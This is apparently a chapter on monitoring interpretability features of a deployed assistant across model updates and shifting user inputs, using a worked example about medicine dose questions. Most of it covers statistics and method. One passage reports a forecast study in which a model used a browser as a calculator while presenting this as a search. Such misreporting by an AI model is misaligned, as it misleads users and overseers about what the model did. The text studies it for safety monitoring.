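How much of each conversation to replay depends on what the operator wants the model effect to include.

| What each version processes | What the model effect includes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The first user message only | How the version represents that message | It misses everything later in the conversation |
| The whole stored transcript | How the version represents identical text | In a replay, the version reads another model's replies |
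| All user messages, with new replies | How the version represents text and what it writes | Later messages may not fit the new replies |
| The transcript up to a user message, with one new reply | How the version represents text and what it writes next | Earlier replies may come from another model |

The input effect is easiest to interpret on the first message, because activations there depend only on the system prompt and the user's words. If the dose feature's input effect is 1.0 point on whole transcripts but close to zero on first messages, the rise comes from the replies or later turns.

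Measuring representation change requires identical text, so the operator should replay whole transcripts. Replaying only the prompts, with each version writing its own replies, measures the update's broader effect on the feature. Suppose the model effect is 1.2 points on whole transcripts and 1.9 points with new replies. The additional 0.7 points would come mostly from what the new version writes. Sampling makes replies vary from run to run, so the operator should generate several for each prompt. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images per prompt for the same reason.

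When a new reply replaces an old one in a longer conversation, the user's later messages may no longer fit. If a user asked "and for a child?" because the old reply gave only the adult dose, the question makes little sense after a new reply that gives both. OpenAI's researchers avoid this by keeping the transcript up to a user message and generating only the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

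They also measured what caused the forecast errors. To isolate the effect of old inputs, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own. To isolate faults in the replay system, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment and compared its new replies with the original ones. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. For example, they forecast that the model would use a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Without the replay system's faults, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

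Williams and colleagues measured behaviour, but the same check works for features. Before trusting the 3.0% and 3.2%, the company should run the new model on the new inputs through its replay system. If the result is 4.2% instead of the 5.0% seen in live traffic, the replay system differs from the live service in some way, such as a missing system prompt or a different template.

Tools make new replies harder to simulate because a new version may search for something the old one never looked up, leaving no logged result to return. Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tool results for coding agents. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to some services. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by guessing.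 Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Replaying a whole transcript avoids the problem because the transcript already contains the tool results.

### Users who adapt to the new model

Even a comparison of only first messages doesn't fully separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the update, because people change what they ask when the assistant changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as a major concern for replays of old traffic. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of people using DALL-E 2, and they reused more of their earlier wording. The researchers assigned the models at random, and participants didn't know which one they had, so the difference between the models caused these changes in prompting.

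In the dose example, people may ask more about medicines because the new version answers such questions better. The crossed comparison counts those extra questions in the input effect of 1.0 point, although people would not have asked them without the update. The figure correctly describes how the text changed, but the company can't conclude that the rate would have risen by that much if it had kept the old model.

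The company can answer that question with a randomised rollout. It gives the new version to a random half of its users and leaves the other half on the old one, so both groups experience the same season, news and pharmacy links. Suppose the rate after three months is 5.0% with the new version and 2.7% with the old one. The update's total effect is 2.3 percentage points, including its influence on what people ask and what the assistant writes. The other 0.7 points of the rise since the first measurement would have happened without the update.

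Running the old model on both groups' conversations shows how much of the 2.3-point difference came from changes in the text. If the feature fires on 3.0% of the new group's conversations and 2.7% of the old group's, the changed text accounts for 0.3 points. Detecting such a small difference requires a large sample. The standard error would be 0.24 points with 10,000 conversations per group, and still about 0.07 with 100,000. The company should assign whole users rather than single conversations, because someone who gets both versions may carry habits from one to the other.

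The old version has to remain in use long enough for people to adapt. In the image experiment, the difference in prompt length appeared within a single session and kept growing over the ten required attempts. People may take much longer to discover that an assistant has become better at medical questions, and a comparison that ends after a week would miss most of the resulting change in their inputs.

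## Finding how a concept has changed in the inputs

In the crossed comparison, the new conversations raised the feature's firing rate in the old model by 1.0 point. People may be asking more dose questions, wording them in ways that activate the feature more often, or writing more text that merely resembles a dose question. To tell these apart, the company needs labels showing which conversations really ask about a dose. The labels can come from people or from a separate language model that stays fixed throughout, but not from the monitored model.

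### Prevalence, hits and false firings

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of conversations that really ask about a dose. The hit rate $h$ is the share of those conversations on which the feature fires, and the false-firing rate $f$ is the share of all other conversations on which it fires. The firing rate is then

$$r = \pi h + (1-\pi) f$$

The monitor gives only $r$, so without labels there is one equation with three unknowns. The table shows how the frozen old model would respond to several changes in the text.

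| Change in the inputs | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-firing rate | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| More dose questions | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| More text that resembles them | 2.0% | 0.80 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| New brand names | 2.0% | 0.55 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Twice as many questions, half as easy to recognise | 4.0% | 0.40 | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The second and third rows have the same firing rate, although only one of them involves more interest in medicine. In the fourth row, people ask about doses as often as before but use brand names that the feature often misses, so the monitor shows a decline. In the last row, interest has doubled but the monitor shows no change. Better recognition alone could not explain a rise to 3.0%, because a feature that fired on every dose question would reach only 2.4%.

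Prevalence is a share, so it can also rise because other conversations disappear. If pupils stop using the assistant for homework in the holidays and traffic falls by 40%, prevalence rises from 2.0% to 3.3% though the number of dose questions stays the same. The company should therefore check that number too.

Suppose that labels give the following values for the four cells of the crossed comparison:

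| | Prevalence | Hit rate | False-firing rate | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old inputs | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Old model, new inputs | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| New model, old inputs | 2.0% | 0.90 | 1.43% | 3.2% |
| New model, new inputs | 3.3% | 0.90 | 2.1% | 5.0% |

The whole input effect under the old model comes from prevalence. The new model recognises dose questions slightly better, but its feature also fires on questions about food supplements, which have become more common. Assuming it fires on half of them, their share of the conversations that are not about doses has grown from about 2.1% to 3.4%. Supplements therefore produce an interaction, as recipes did in the simplified case in the previous section. About 0.6 of the interaction's 0.8 points come from additional false firings, and most of the rest comes from the higher hit rate applied to more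 dose questions.

The old model's feature didn't fire on supplement questions, so their growth had no effect on its firing rate. Which text counts as a lookalike depends on the model version, and a frozen model's firing rate can fail to reflect a change in the inputs that affects the new model's rate. Real dose questions grew by 65% as a share of conversations, while the live firing rate grew by 150%.

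### Which conversations to label

Estimating the hit rate requires labelling conversations on which the feature didn't fire as well as those on which it did, because the questions it missed are all in the first group. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity score can't replace these labels, because it measures hits on text modelled on the feature's own examples, and a new brand name may look nothing like them.

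In a sample of 10,000 new conversations, the old model's feature would fire on about 303, of which 264 are dose questions. It would miss another 66 dose questions among the remaining 9,697 conversations. If people label all 303 and a random 1,000 of the rest, they will find about seven missed questions. Scaled up, that gives an estimate of about 66 missed questions with a standard error of about 25, so the hit rate is between 0.74 and 0.87 within one standard error. This check would clearly show a fall in the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.55, but not a fall to 0.75.

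Labelling a larger share of the most likely candidates, then correcting for the uneven sampling, is more efficient. Suppose a keyword search for "mg", "tablet" and similar words finds 500 silent conversations that contain 60 of the 66 missed questions. Labelling all 500 and a random 500 of the rest takes the same amount of work and cuts the standard error to about 10.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, which estimates daily what share of views goes to content that breaks a given rule. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. The score affects precision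 but does not bias the estimate, provided that every item has some chance of selection. In a simulation with a less accurate score, the confidence intervals widened by up to 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Even the monitored feature could therefore serve as the score, though not as the label. Relying too heavily on the score reduces precision. In another simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the original score, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

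The labellers also need a written definition, and both periods have to use the same version of it. If the company decides that "how much vitamin D should I take?" is a dose question, some of the new model's false firings become hits and prevalence goes up, even though the text and the firing rate haven't changed.

### Comparing two sets of text with a fixed reader

Labels show which of the three quantities changed. Reading fifty false firings from each period may be enough to find the text responsible. For larger collections, or when nobody knows what to look for, researchers have built tools that compare whole datasets.

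To compare two datasets, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass every text through the same fixed model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features. They record which features fire anywhere in each text, then calculate how much the share of texts in which each feature fires differs between the datasets. A language model writes new descriptions for the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses about how the datasets differ. A judge model then checks each hypothesis against every text. Because the model is fixed, any difference between the datasets has to come from the text.

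They first tried the method on differences they already knew, in film descriptions sorted by genre and in chatbot answers rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 to 1. The SAE scored 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5's own descriptions of the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE had no clear advantage in accuracy on these tests.

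The SAE did better at comparing one model's answers with those of nine others. Its hypotheses passed the judge's check more often than those of two pipelines built only from language models, and it used 3.5 million tokens, compared with their 25 and 27 million. One confirmed hypothesis was that Grok-4 asked for more context far more often than the other models, 46 points ahead of GPT-5. With only two models to compare, the SAE used about half as many tokens as the pipelines, and its hypotheses covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. A company comparing one month with another is also making a two-way comparison. If it compares many months, it can reuse the stored feature values, and the reduction in tokens should grow.

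Co-firing can also reveal a concept in a new context. Jiang and colleagues hid a few invented texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the combinations by looking for features that fired together although their descriptions had little in common. A language model that read the whole collection in ten different orders found the combinations in only some of those runs.

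An operator can't use a fixed reader to detect features missing from its dictionary. Only 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 features came with descriptions, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many features for harmful content. An operator who wants to detect new forms of drug misuse could need the removed features.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, address this gap for images. One branch of their method resembles that of Jiang and colleagues. It runs both datasets through CLIP, a fixed image encoder, and an SAE, and ranks features by how far their activation distributions differ. The other branch needs no dictionary. It trains a small classifier on CLIP's output to estimate, for each image $x$,

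$$\log \frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)}$$

the logarithm of how much likelier the image is in dataset $A$ than in $B$. It then retrieves the ten most typical images from each side, and language models caption them and describe the difference.

Their benchmark simulates a small change in mixed traffic. In one case, both datasets consist of dog photographs, but some in one include surfboards and some in the other include motorcycles. These distinctive images make up about 5% to 50% of each set. The score measures how close in meaning the missing word is to the best of the method's suggestions, with 1 for identical.

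| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| VisDiff, which captions a random sample of images | 0.30 |
| GSCLIP, which chooses from a fixed list of words | 0.47 |
| SAE branch, five suggestions | 0.55 |
| Classifier branch, five suggestions | 0.62 |
| Three suggestions from the SAE and two from the classifier | 0.68 |

VisDiff took 5.4 hours and the SAE branch took 0.96. VisDiff did worse as the distinctive images became rarer, as expected from random sampling, but the SAE branch did not. Given the same number of suggestions, the classifier outscored the SAE. The scores also give credit for near misses. In a stricter test, the exact word was among LatentDiff's top five suggestions in 24% of cases, compared with 12% for GSCLIP. Flora and colleagues point out that some misses are reasonable, such as "pasture" for horses.

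The classifier idea carries over easily to text. The company could train a classifier on activations from a fixed model to separate January's false firings from June's, then read the conversations it classifies with the highest confidence. In the invented case, most of the June ones would be about vitamins and protein powder.

### When the content of a feature changes

Two of the clearest published examples of content changing within one feature come from the study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum that produced the alerts described earlier. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label every post three times for each feature and took the majority vote. They then trained a tiny SAE on the 5,568 posts labelled as requests for help, giving it four features and allowing only one to be active per post.

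| Share of help requests | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How to use ChatGPT, or asking for guidance | 61% | 26% |
| ChatGPT not working as expected | 17% | 32% |
| Creating or editing images | 0% | 6% |
| None of these | 22% | 37% |

Dai and colleagues interpret this as a change in what users expect. Early posters wanted to know how to use the product, while later ones had firm ideas of what it should do and complained when it didn't. Counting help requests would not have shown this change.

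The last row weakens the result a little. By November, more than a third of the posts fitted none of the four features, so the small dictionary described the later posts less well. Still, the fall in how-to questions would disappear only if nearly all of November's unassigned posts were how-to questions and none of January's were. The rise in complaints is less certain because the possible ranges overlap more, at 17–39% in January and 32–69% in November.

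The other example is a feature for posts that contain "bot" or "chatbot". These posts became much less common, which suggests that people had stopped thinking of ChatGPT as one chatbot among many. The share of them about building chatbots fell from 17% to 9%, while the share about chatbots' psychological effects on people rose from 1% to 24%. An operator who saw only the falling total might have dropped the feature from the watch list just as its content became more worrying. Here too, 48% of the posts fitted none of the subgroups.

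### Errors in the labels

A labeller makes the same two kinds of mistake as a feature, so the same formula applies. If the labeller recognises a share $a$ of real dose questions and wrongly labels a share $b$ of the others, the measured prevalence is $\tilde\pi = a\pi + b(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

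$$\pi = \frac{\tilde\pi - b}{a - b}$$

For rare concepts, false positives cause most of the error in measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false positives as true ones. Correcting for labelling errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search 2,977 British police incident logs for signs of vulnerability. Adjusting for errors found by human reviewers cut the share in the "uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7%.

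Suppose the company's labeller has $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5\%$. It would measure prevalences of 2.4% and 3.6% instead of 2.0% and 3.3%, so the measured rise is almost right. The measured hit rate is much less accurate. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the feature's, the old model's hit rate appears to be 0.64 on the old inputs and 0.69 on the new ones, when it was 0.80 on both. Many of the dose questions the feature seems to miss are not dose questions, and the feature seems to improve only because real dose questions have become more common. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same problem in simulated medical tests, where label errors distorted a test's measured hit rate by up to 0.37 at a disease prevalence of 10%.

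Labelling mistakes are harder to correct when they match the model's own. If the labeller, like the new model, mistook supplement questions for dose questions, it would count the model's false firings as hits, and the company would conclude that interest in medicines had surged. A majority vote like the one in the Reddit study removes random errors but not an error common to all three votes.

The correction requires human-checked examples, ideally a random sample from each period. If reviewers find five false positives among 1,000 conversations that are not about doses, the uncertainty in $b$ alone adds a standard error of 0.23 percentage points to the prevalence, more than the 0.14 points from sampling 10,000 conversations. Pinterest therefore reports uncorrected figures until $b$ reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, but for the company monitoring conversations about doses,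 $b$ is already a fifth of it.

### Labels that drift

If $b$ rose from 0.5% to 1.5% between the two periods, the measured prevalence would rise from 2.4% to 3.4% even though the real prevalence stayed at 2.0%. Human labellers can drift this far within a single project. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, annotators marked the sentences they found annoying. One annotator's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Because the sentences came in random order, the shift affected all the groups under comparison about equally. The company can guard against drift in the same way, by mixing January's and June's conversations in one batch and hiding the dates. Repeating some items unannounced shows how consistent each labeller is. In that study, the two annotators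 gave the same label again for 61 and 67 of 80 repeats.

People can also judge a concept differently depending on how common it is. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target. Making the target rare can raise the share they miss from 10% to 30–40%. In sorting tasks without feedback, people may instead widen the category as clear cases disappear. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect of this kind in judgements of psychiatric symptoms. These experiments typically compared frequencies much further apart than 2.0% and 3.3%. The greater danger for the company is labelling a random batch in one period and a batch full of likely dose questions in the other.

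When a language model labels the inputs, its provider may replace it. Dobi and colleagues pin the version where they can and save the prompt, policy and model version with every label. They found that models differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so they test every update on examples labelled by experts. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for annotation in software research, recommends rerunning the labeller on a fixed set whenever the model, prompt or settings change.

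A fixed set goes out of date, just as the reference panel does. A labeller that has never seen the new brand names may miss the same questions as the feature, and the hit rate will then look stable at 0.80. So people have to label some fresh conversations in every period, including ones that neither the feature nor the labeller flagged. These people may disagree with one another. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts judging whether scientific terms had changed their meaning agreed with each other no better than with language models. After an alert, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends those that most influence the estimate to experts before treating the rise as real.

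## Checking that new inputs have not made the dictionary inaccurate

In the earlier example, new brand names lowered the feature's hit rate from 0.80 to 0.55. The model was frozen, so the drop can't be due to a change in how it represents doses. The model may not represent the new names as medicines, in which case its activations contain nothing for the feature to detect. Or there may be a dictionary mismatch, where the model does represent the names as medicines, but in a way that the SAE captures poorly.

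Mismatch can arise because training fits each feature's encoder weights to one body of text. Suppose that in this text, a request for an amount adds 0.6 to the dose feature's score, a familiar drug name adds another 0.6, and the feature fires above 1.0. If the model represents a new brand name in a slightly different direction, the name may add only 0.3. The score is then 0.9 and the feature doesn't fire, even though the model processed the question correctly. Unfamiliar text can also cause false firings. A question about 3D printer settings might add 0.6 because it requests an amount, and its other content might happen to add 0.5, so the feature would fire at 1.1.

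### The faithfulness gap

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe mismatch geometrically. They start from the second-moment matrix, which averages the products of every pair of entries in the activation $h$ over inputs from a distribution $P$:

$$M_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[h(x)\,h(x)^{\top}\big]$$

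The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the activations are largest on average. The first $r$ of them span the "active subspace", and $\Pi_P$ is the projection onto it. The $r$ main directions of the decoder matrix span a second subspace, with projection $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two on new inputs:

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

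The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular, which is about 11.3 for the $r = 64$ used in the main measurements.

Lim and colleagues prove a limit on how far new inputs can turn the active subspace:

$$\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}} \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

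Here $\gamma$ is the difference in strength between the weakest direction inside the old active subspace and the strongest one outside it. Unless those two directions were almost equally strong, a small change in the second-moment matrix can turn the subspace only slightly, so a dictionary that was well aligned with the old subspace stays fairly well aligned.

They also show that, when there is a gap, projecting new activations onto the dictionary's subspace loses more than projecting them onto the best subspace of the same size. The extra loss lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$, so any gap adds some loss, and halving the gap cuts the upper limit to a quarter. This result concerns projections, whereas an SAE rebuilds each activation from a few active features, so its error can differ.

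In a toy network, the gap and the reconstruction error grew together as the researchers distorted the inputs. The pattern was less clear in real language models. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B and tested them on web pages collected after the models' training, on financial filings, and on prompts written to induce hallucinations. GPT-2's active subspace on the later web pages overlapped by 82% with its active subspace on the original kind of text, but the overlap was only 17% for the filings. The SAE's subspace overlapped with GPT-2's active subspace by 26% on the original kind of text and by 6% on the filings, so most of the gap between the two existed before the inputs changed. One likely reason is that the decoder's main directions weight rare and common features equally, while the active subspace depends mainly on what the model represents often and strongly.

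The same weighting makes the gap less useful for checking a single feature. Dose questions make up a few percent of conversations and hardly affect the second-moment matrix, so the dictionary could represent all of them inaccurately without much change in $\Delta$.

### A repair that keeps every firing

Lim and colleagues also propose a way to realign the dictionary without touching the encoder. It has two steps:

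1. Rotate the decoder's directions into the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that moves the dictionary least.
2. Run new text through the old encoder, and use regression to find the decoder weights that best rebuild the activations from the resulting feature values. Penalties discourage the weights from leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

Neither step needs labels or gradient-based training. With about 2,000 activations, the calculation took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, excluding the search for good settings. Retraining on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and four hours for Pythia. The table gives the results for the Pythia SAE. The last three columns show how much the model's prediction loss changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations, so 0 is best.

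| Text | Faithfulness gap | Original SAE | Realigned | Retrained on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the SAE's training text | 9.95 | 0.0246 | 0.0242 | Not tested |
| Later web pages | 10.20 | 0.0216 | 0.0207 | 0.0563 |
| Financial filings | 11.10 | 0.0170 | 0.0098 | 0.0261 |
| Prompts that induce hallucinations | 11.03 | 0.0252 | 0.0163 | 0.0209 |

Realignment reduced the loss change on every kind of text, while retraining increased it on two of the three new kinds. Lim and colleagues also removed each prompt's 32 strongest features and measured how far the model's score for its predicted token fell, relative to the fall from removing all features. The realigned SAEs did better on this measure than the originals in all six combinations of model and new text, and better than every retraining method in five. The gain was much smaller in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where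 the measure rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

The results are weaker evidence that the new text damaged the dictionary. The original SAE did about as well on the hallucination prompts as on familiar text, and better on the filings, where the gap was largest. Realignment also raised the feature-removal score from 1.438 to 1.508 on unseen text from the SAE's own training source, so an improvement after adaptation doesn't prove that the inputs have shifted. A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. For a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, in GPT-2, the rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the feature-removal score from 0.74 to 0.44. Adding the second step raised it to 0.96.

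The unchanged encoder is also the method's main limitation for someone counting how often a feature fires. Every feature fires on the same text as before, so the dose feature would still miss the new brand names. The method changes each feature's direction, and therefore its effect on the model's output when the reconstruction is used. Lim and colleagues caution that a feature's meaning and causal effects can change even when its activations don't. On a prompt whose next word was "American", three features favoured unrelated words over nationalities before realignment and nationalities afterwards, although their activations stayed the same. In a broader test of three concept families, each feature's effect kept its sign in 93% to 96% of cases. Top activating examples wouldn't reveal the other cases, because those examples depend only on the encoder.

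### The same request in different words

Features can also change when people make the same request in a different form. Mei and Ma, who compared added context with small edits (discussed earlier), also measured how many features stayed active after each change. The table gives the average overlap, which is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Overlap |
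|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | "The office window was closed before lunch" comes first | 0.38 |
| Competing instruction | A note to ignore an unrelated remark comes first | 0.36 |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request" comes first | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 0.69 |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 0.78 |

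They then looked for features that moved in the same direction in at least four of five versions of a change. On versions they had set aside, 95% of these features' responses went in the expected direction, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool. So a new template can cause a shift that lasts as long as the template stays in place.

Such a shift can occur without a dictionary error. When Mei and Ma stopped Pythia from attending to the added text, the feature changes shrank to 5–10% of their original size. The model's activations had changed because the context was different, and the SAE reflected that change. Such shifts can still matter to an operator. In two classifiers that used SAE features to recognise harmful requests, the rewritten prompts reversed 4–10% of decisions, depending on the type of change.

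In a TopK SAE, competition between features at the cutoff adds a second source of instability, as the paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues showed. As a warning sign, they also computed the share of texts in which the last selected feature scores less than 0.01 above the first rejected one. This share rose from 10% to 54% as the number of active features grew from 32 to 128. Calculating it requires no labels, so the operator can compare old and new inputs. If the share is higher on the new inputs, more features are being selected or rejected because of small differences in score.

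### Signals of unfamiliar text

Several 2026 studies use similar signals to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they appear to disagree about the direction of the effect. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unfamiliar text activates more features. They trained a small GPT-2 model and its SAEs on simple stories without typing errors, then added errors to the stories. With an error in every word, the number of different features active in a text rose by nearly 30%. They combine this effect with reconstruction error in an "energy score":

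$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $s$ is the median error on the training text. The second term gives each feature's value $z_i$ more weight the less often the feature fired in training, where $p_i$ is how often it fired. A feature that fired 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one that fired half the time has a weight of zero. Errors in half the words raised the average score from 528 to 569. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so the measure is better for comparing collections than for judging single messages.

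Llama 3.1 8B also activated more features when Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into exam questions. Errors in 5% of the words lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. Part of the increase in features could simply be because misspelled words often split into more tokens. The small model did not have this problem because its inputs were single characters. The method also needs an SAE whose number of active features can vary, so it does not work with TopK SAEs.

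With a TopK SAE, unfamiliarity has to appear in how strongly the features activate. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) studied a classifier that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Each class had its own core features, which hardly overlapped with those of other classes. When the classifier mistook an unfamiliar image for a plant pot, for example, the image activated the core features for plant pots, but more weakly than a real plant pot did. The activity was also spread more evenly. Their score measures this difference in profile.

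Karmacharya and colleagues instead compare an image's features with the average for its predicted class, at several layers of an image classifier. On their main model, their method ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 89.4% for the best earlier method. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it accepted 26% of unfamiliar ones, and 84% of those in the unfamiliar collection most like the familiar images. Ordinary changes in traffic are probably closer to that collection than to the ones that were easier to detect. Corrupted images stood out most in earlier layers, so an SAE attached near the end of a network can miss some shifts.

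Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report what seems to be the opposite of Suresh and colleagues' finding. In Qwen2.5 models, harder questions concentrated the activation in fewer of its numbers. The effect appeared with harder mathematics, more answer options, longer contexts, and texts that contradicted what the model had learned. It was clear in averages but noisy for single questions, and it was weak in intermediate layers.

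| Study | Quantity measured | Effect of unfamiliar or harder inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Number of active features, in SAEs without a fixed limit | More features and larger reconstruction error |
| Oh and colleagues | Strength of a class's core features in a TopK SAE | Weaker and more even activity |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | Similarity to the class's average feature values in a TopK SAE | Lower similarity |
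| Jin and colleagues | Concentration of the raw activation in the final layer | More concentrated activity |

These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. An SAE's feature directions don't line up with the individual numbers in an activation vector, so a vector dominated by a few numbers may still need many features to describe it. Hard questions also aren't always unfamiliar. An operator should therefore not assume in advance whether the number of active features or their strength will rise or fall, and should raise an alert when either moves far from its baseline.

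None of these signals shows whether a particular feature has become inaccurate. For example, the misspelled text in the small GPT-2 experiment was new to both the model and the SAE, so either could have caused the rise. The company has to test the dose questions directly.

### Four checks on the dose feature

Suppose the model stays fixed and the company labels 400 dose questions from the new inputs, half with familiar drug names and half with new brand names. The feature fires on 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, which together give the hit rate of 0.55.

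| Check | Result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error by group | Clearly higher for new names | The dictionary omits more of what the model represents in these questions |
| | Similar for both | There is no broad mismatch, but this one feature may still be inaccurate |
| Probe trained on labelled new examples | Recognises dose questions with new names | The model represents them as such, and the feature misses them |
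| | Does not recognise them | The model may not represent them as dose questions at this layer, so a new dictionary may not help |
| Rewordings | The feature returns when a familiar name replaces the new one | The name causes the failure |
| | The feature drops out equally often when familiar questions are reworded | The feature is generally unreliable, whatever the new inputs |
| Dictionary refitted on new inputs | Improves much more on new text than on old | The old dictionary did not suit the new text |
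| | Improves equally on both | The old dictionary had room for improvement anyway |

For the first check, the company should measure error on the tokens that matter, such as the drug name and the end of the question, because an average over the whole conversation would dilute the difference. It should also divide the error in both groups by the same variance. Otherwise, a group of very similar texts will appear to have a larger unexplained share even if its error is the same. A dictionary with low error may still miss features, since the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data explained most of the variance but missed most of the features.

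The probe's training data should include questions that mention the new brands without asking about a dose, such as "who makes this?", so that the probe can't succeed by detecting names alone. It should then be tested on brands that weren't in its training data. A second probe, trained only on familiar names, shows whether the model represents the new questions along the same direction as the old ones. If this probe also detects the new questions, the fault probably lies in the feature's weights, its threshold or competition from other features.

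The company can then train a probe on the SAE's reconstructions. If this probe works too, other features carry the missing information, and the company can add them to the dose family. If it fails where the probe on the original activations succeeded, the reconstructions probably leave that information out.

Rewordings should change one thing at a time and keep the system prompt and message format the same, because both strongly affect features. People should confirm that each version still asks for the same dose. In the feature's stored scores, a fall from 1.2 to 0.9 suggests that the feature only just fails to detect the question, while a fall to zero suggests that it doesn't respond to the question at all.

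Refitting the dictionary is the check that takes the most compute and is hardest to interpret. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a single domain consistently explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general ones for the same Gemma 2 models. Specialising can therefore improve a dictionary considerably even if nothing has changed over time, so the company should also refit on an equal amount of old text and compare the two gains. An automatic retraining rule like PuLSE's doesn't show what the old dictionary had missed.

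Retraining from scratch also breaks the feature's history, because the new dictionary will contain somewhat different features. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) found that fine-tuning the old SAE worked well on the new domain but erased most of what the SAE had learned about general text. The paper instead proposes leaving the old SAE unchanged and training a second one on its reconstruction error for the new text. Adding the two outputs gave the best balance between new and general text. With this approach, the original dose feature keeps its history, and any new feature for the brand names can join the family. If the company still has its old conversations, it can run the second SAE on them to give the enlarged family a baseline.

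## Finding what an update did to a feature

In the crossed comparison, the update raised the dose feature's firing rate on the old conversations from 2.0% to 3.2%. Both runs used the same text and the same dictionary, so the increase must come from changes in the model's activations. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the feature fires on about 120 more. About 20 of these are labeled as dose questions, which the feature used to miss, and about 100 as questions about food supplements. The two increases may have different causes, which a token-by-token comparison of the versions can separate.

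### Comparing scores on identical text

The company runs both versions on the same stored tokens and saves the feature's score at each token before applying the threshold. It needs these scores because the feature's value is zero whenever the score is below the threshold, however close it came. The comparison works only if developers trained the new version from the old one. Models trained separately use unrelated coordinates, so the old dictionary would give meaningless results on the new model.

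The company can then fit a straight line to the pairs of scores:

$$s_{\text{new}} = a + b\,s_{\text{old}} + e$$

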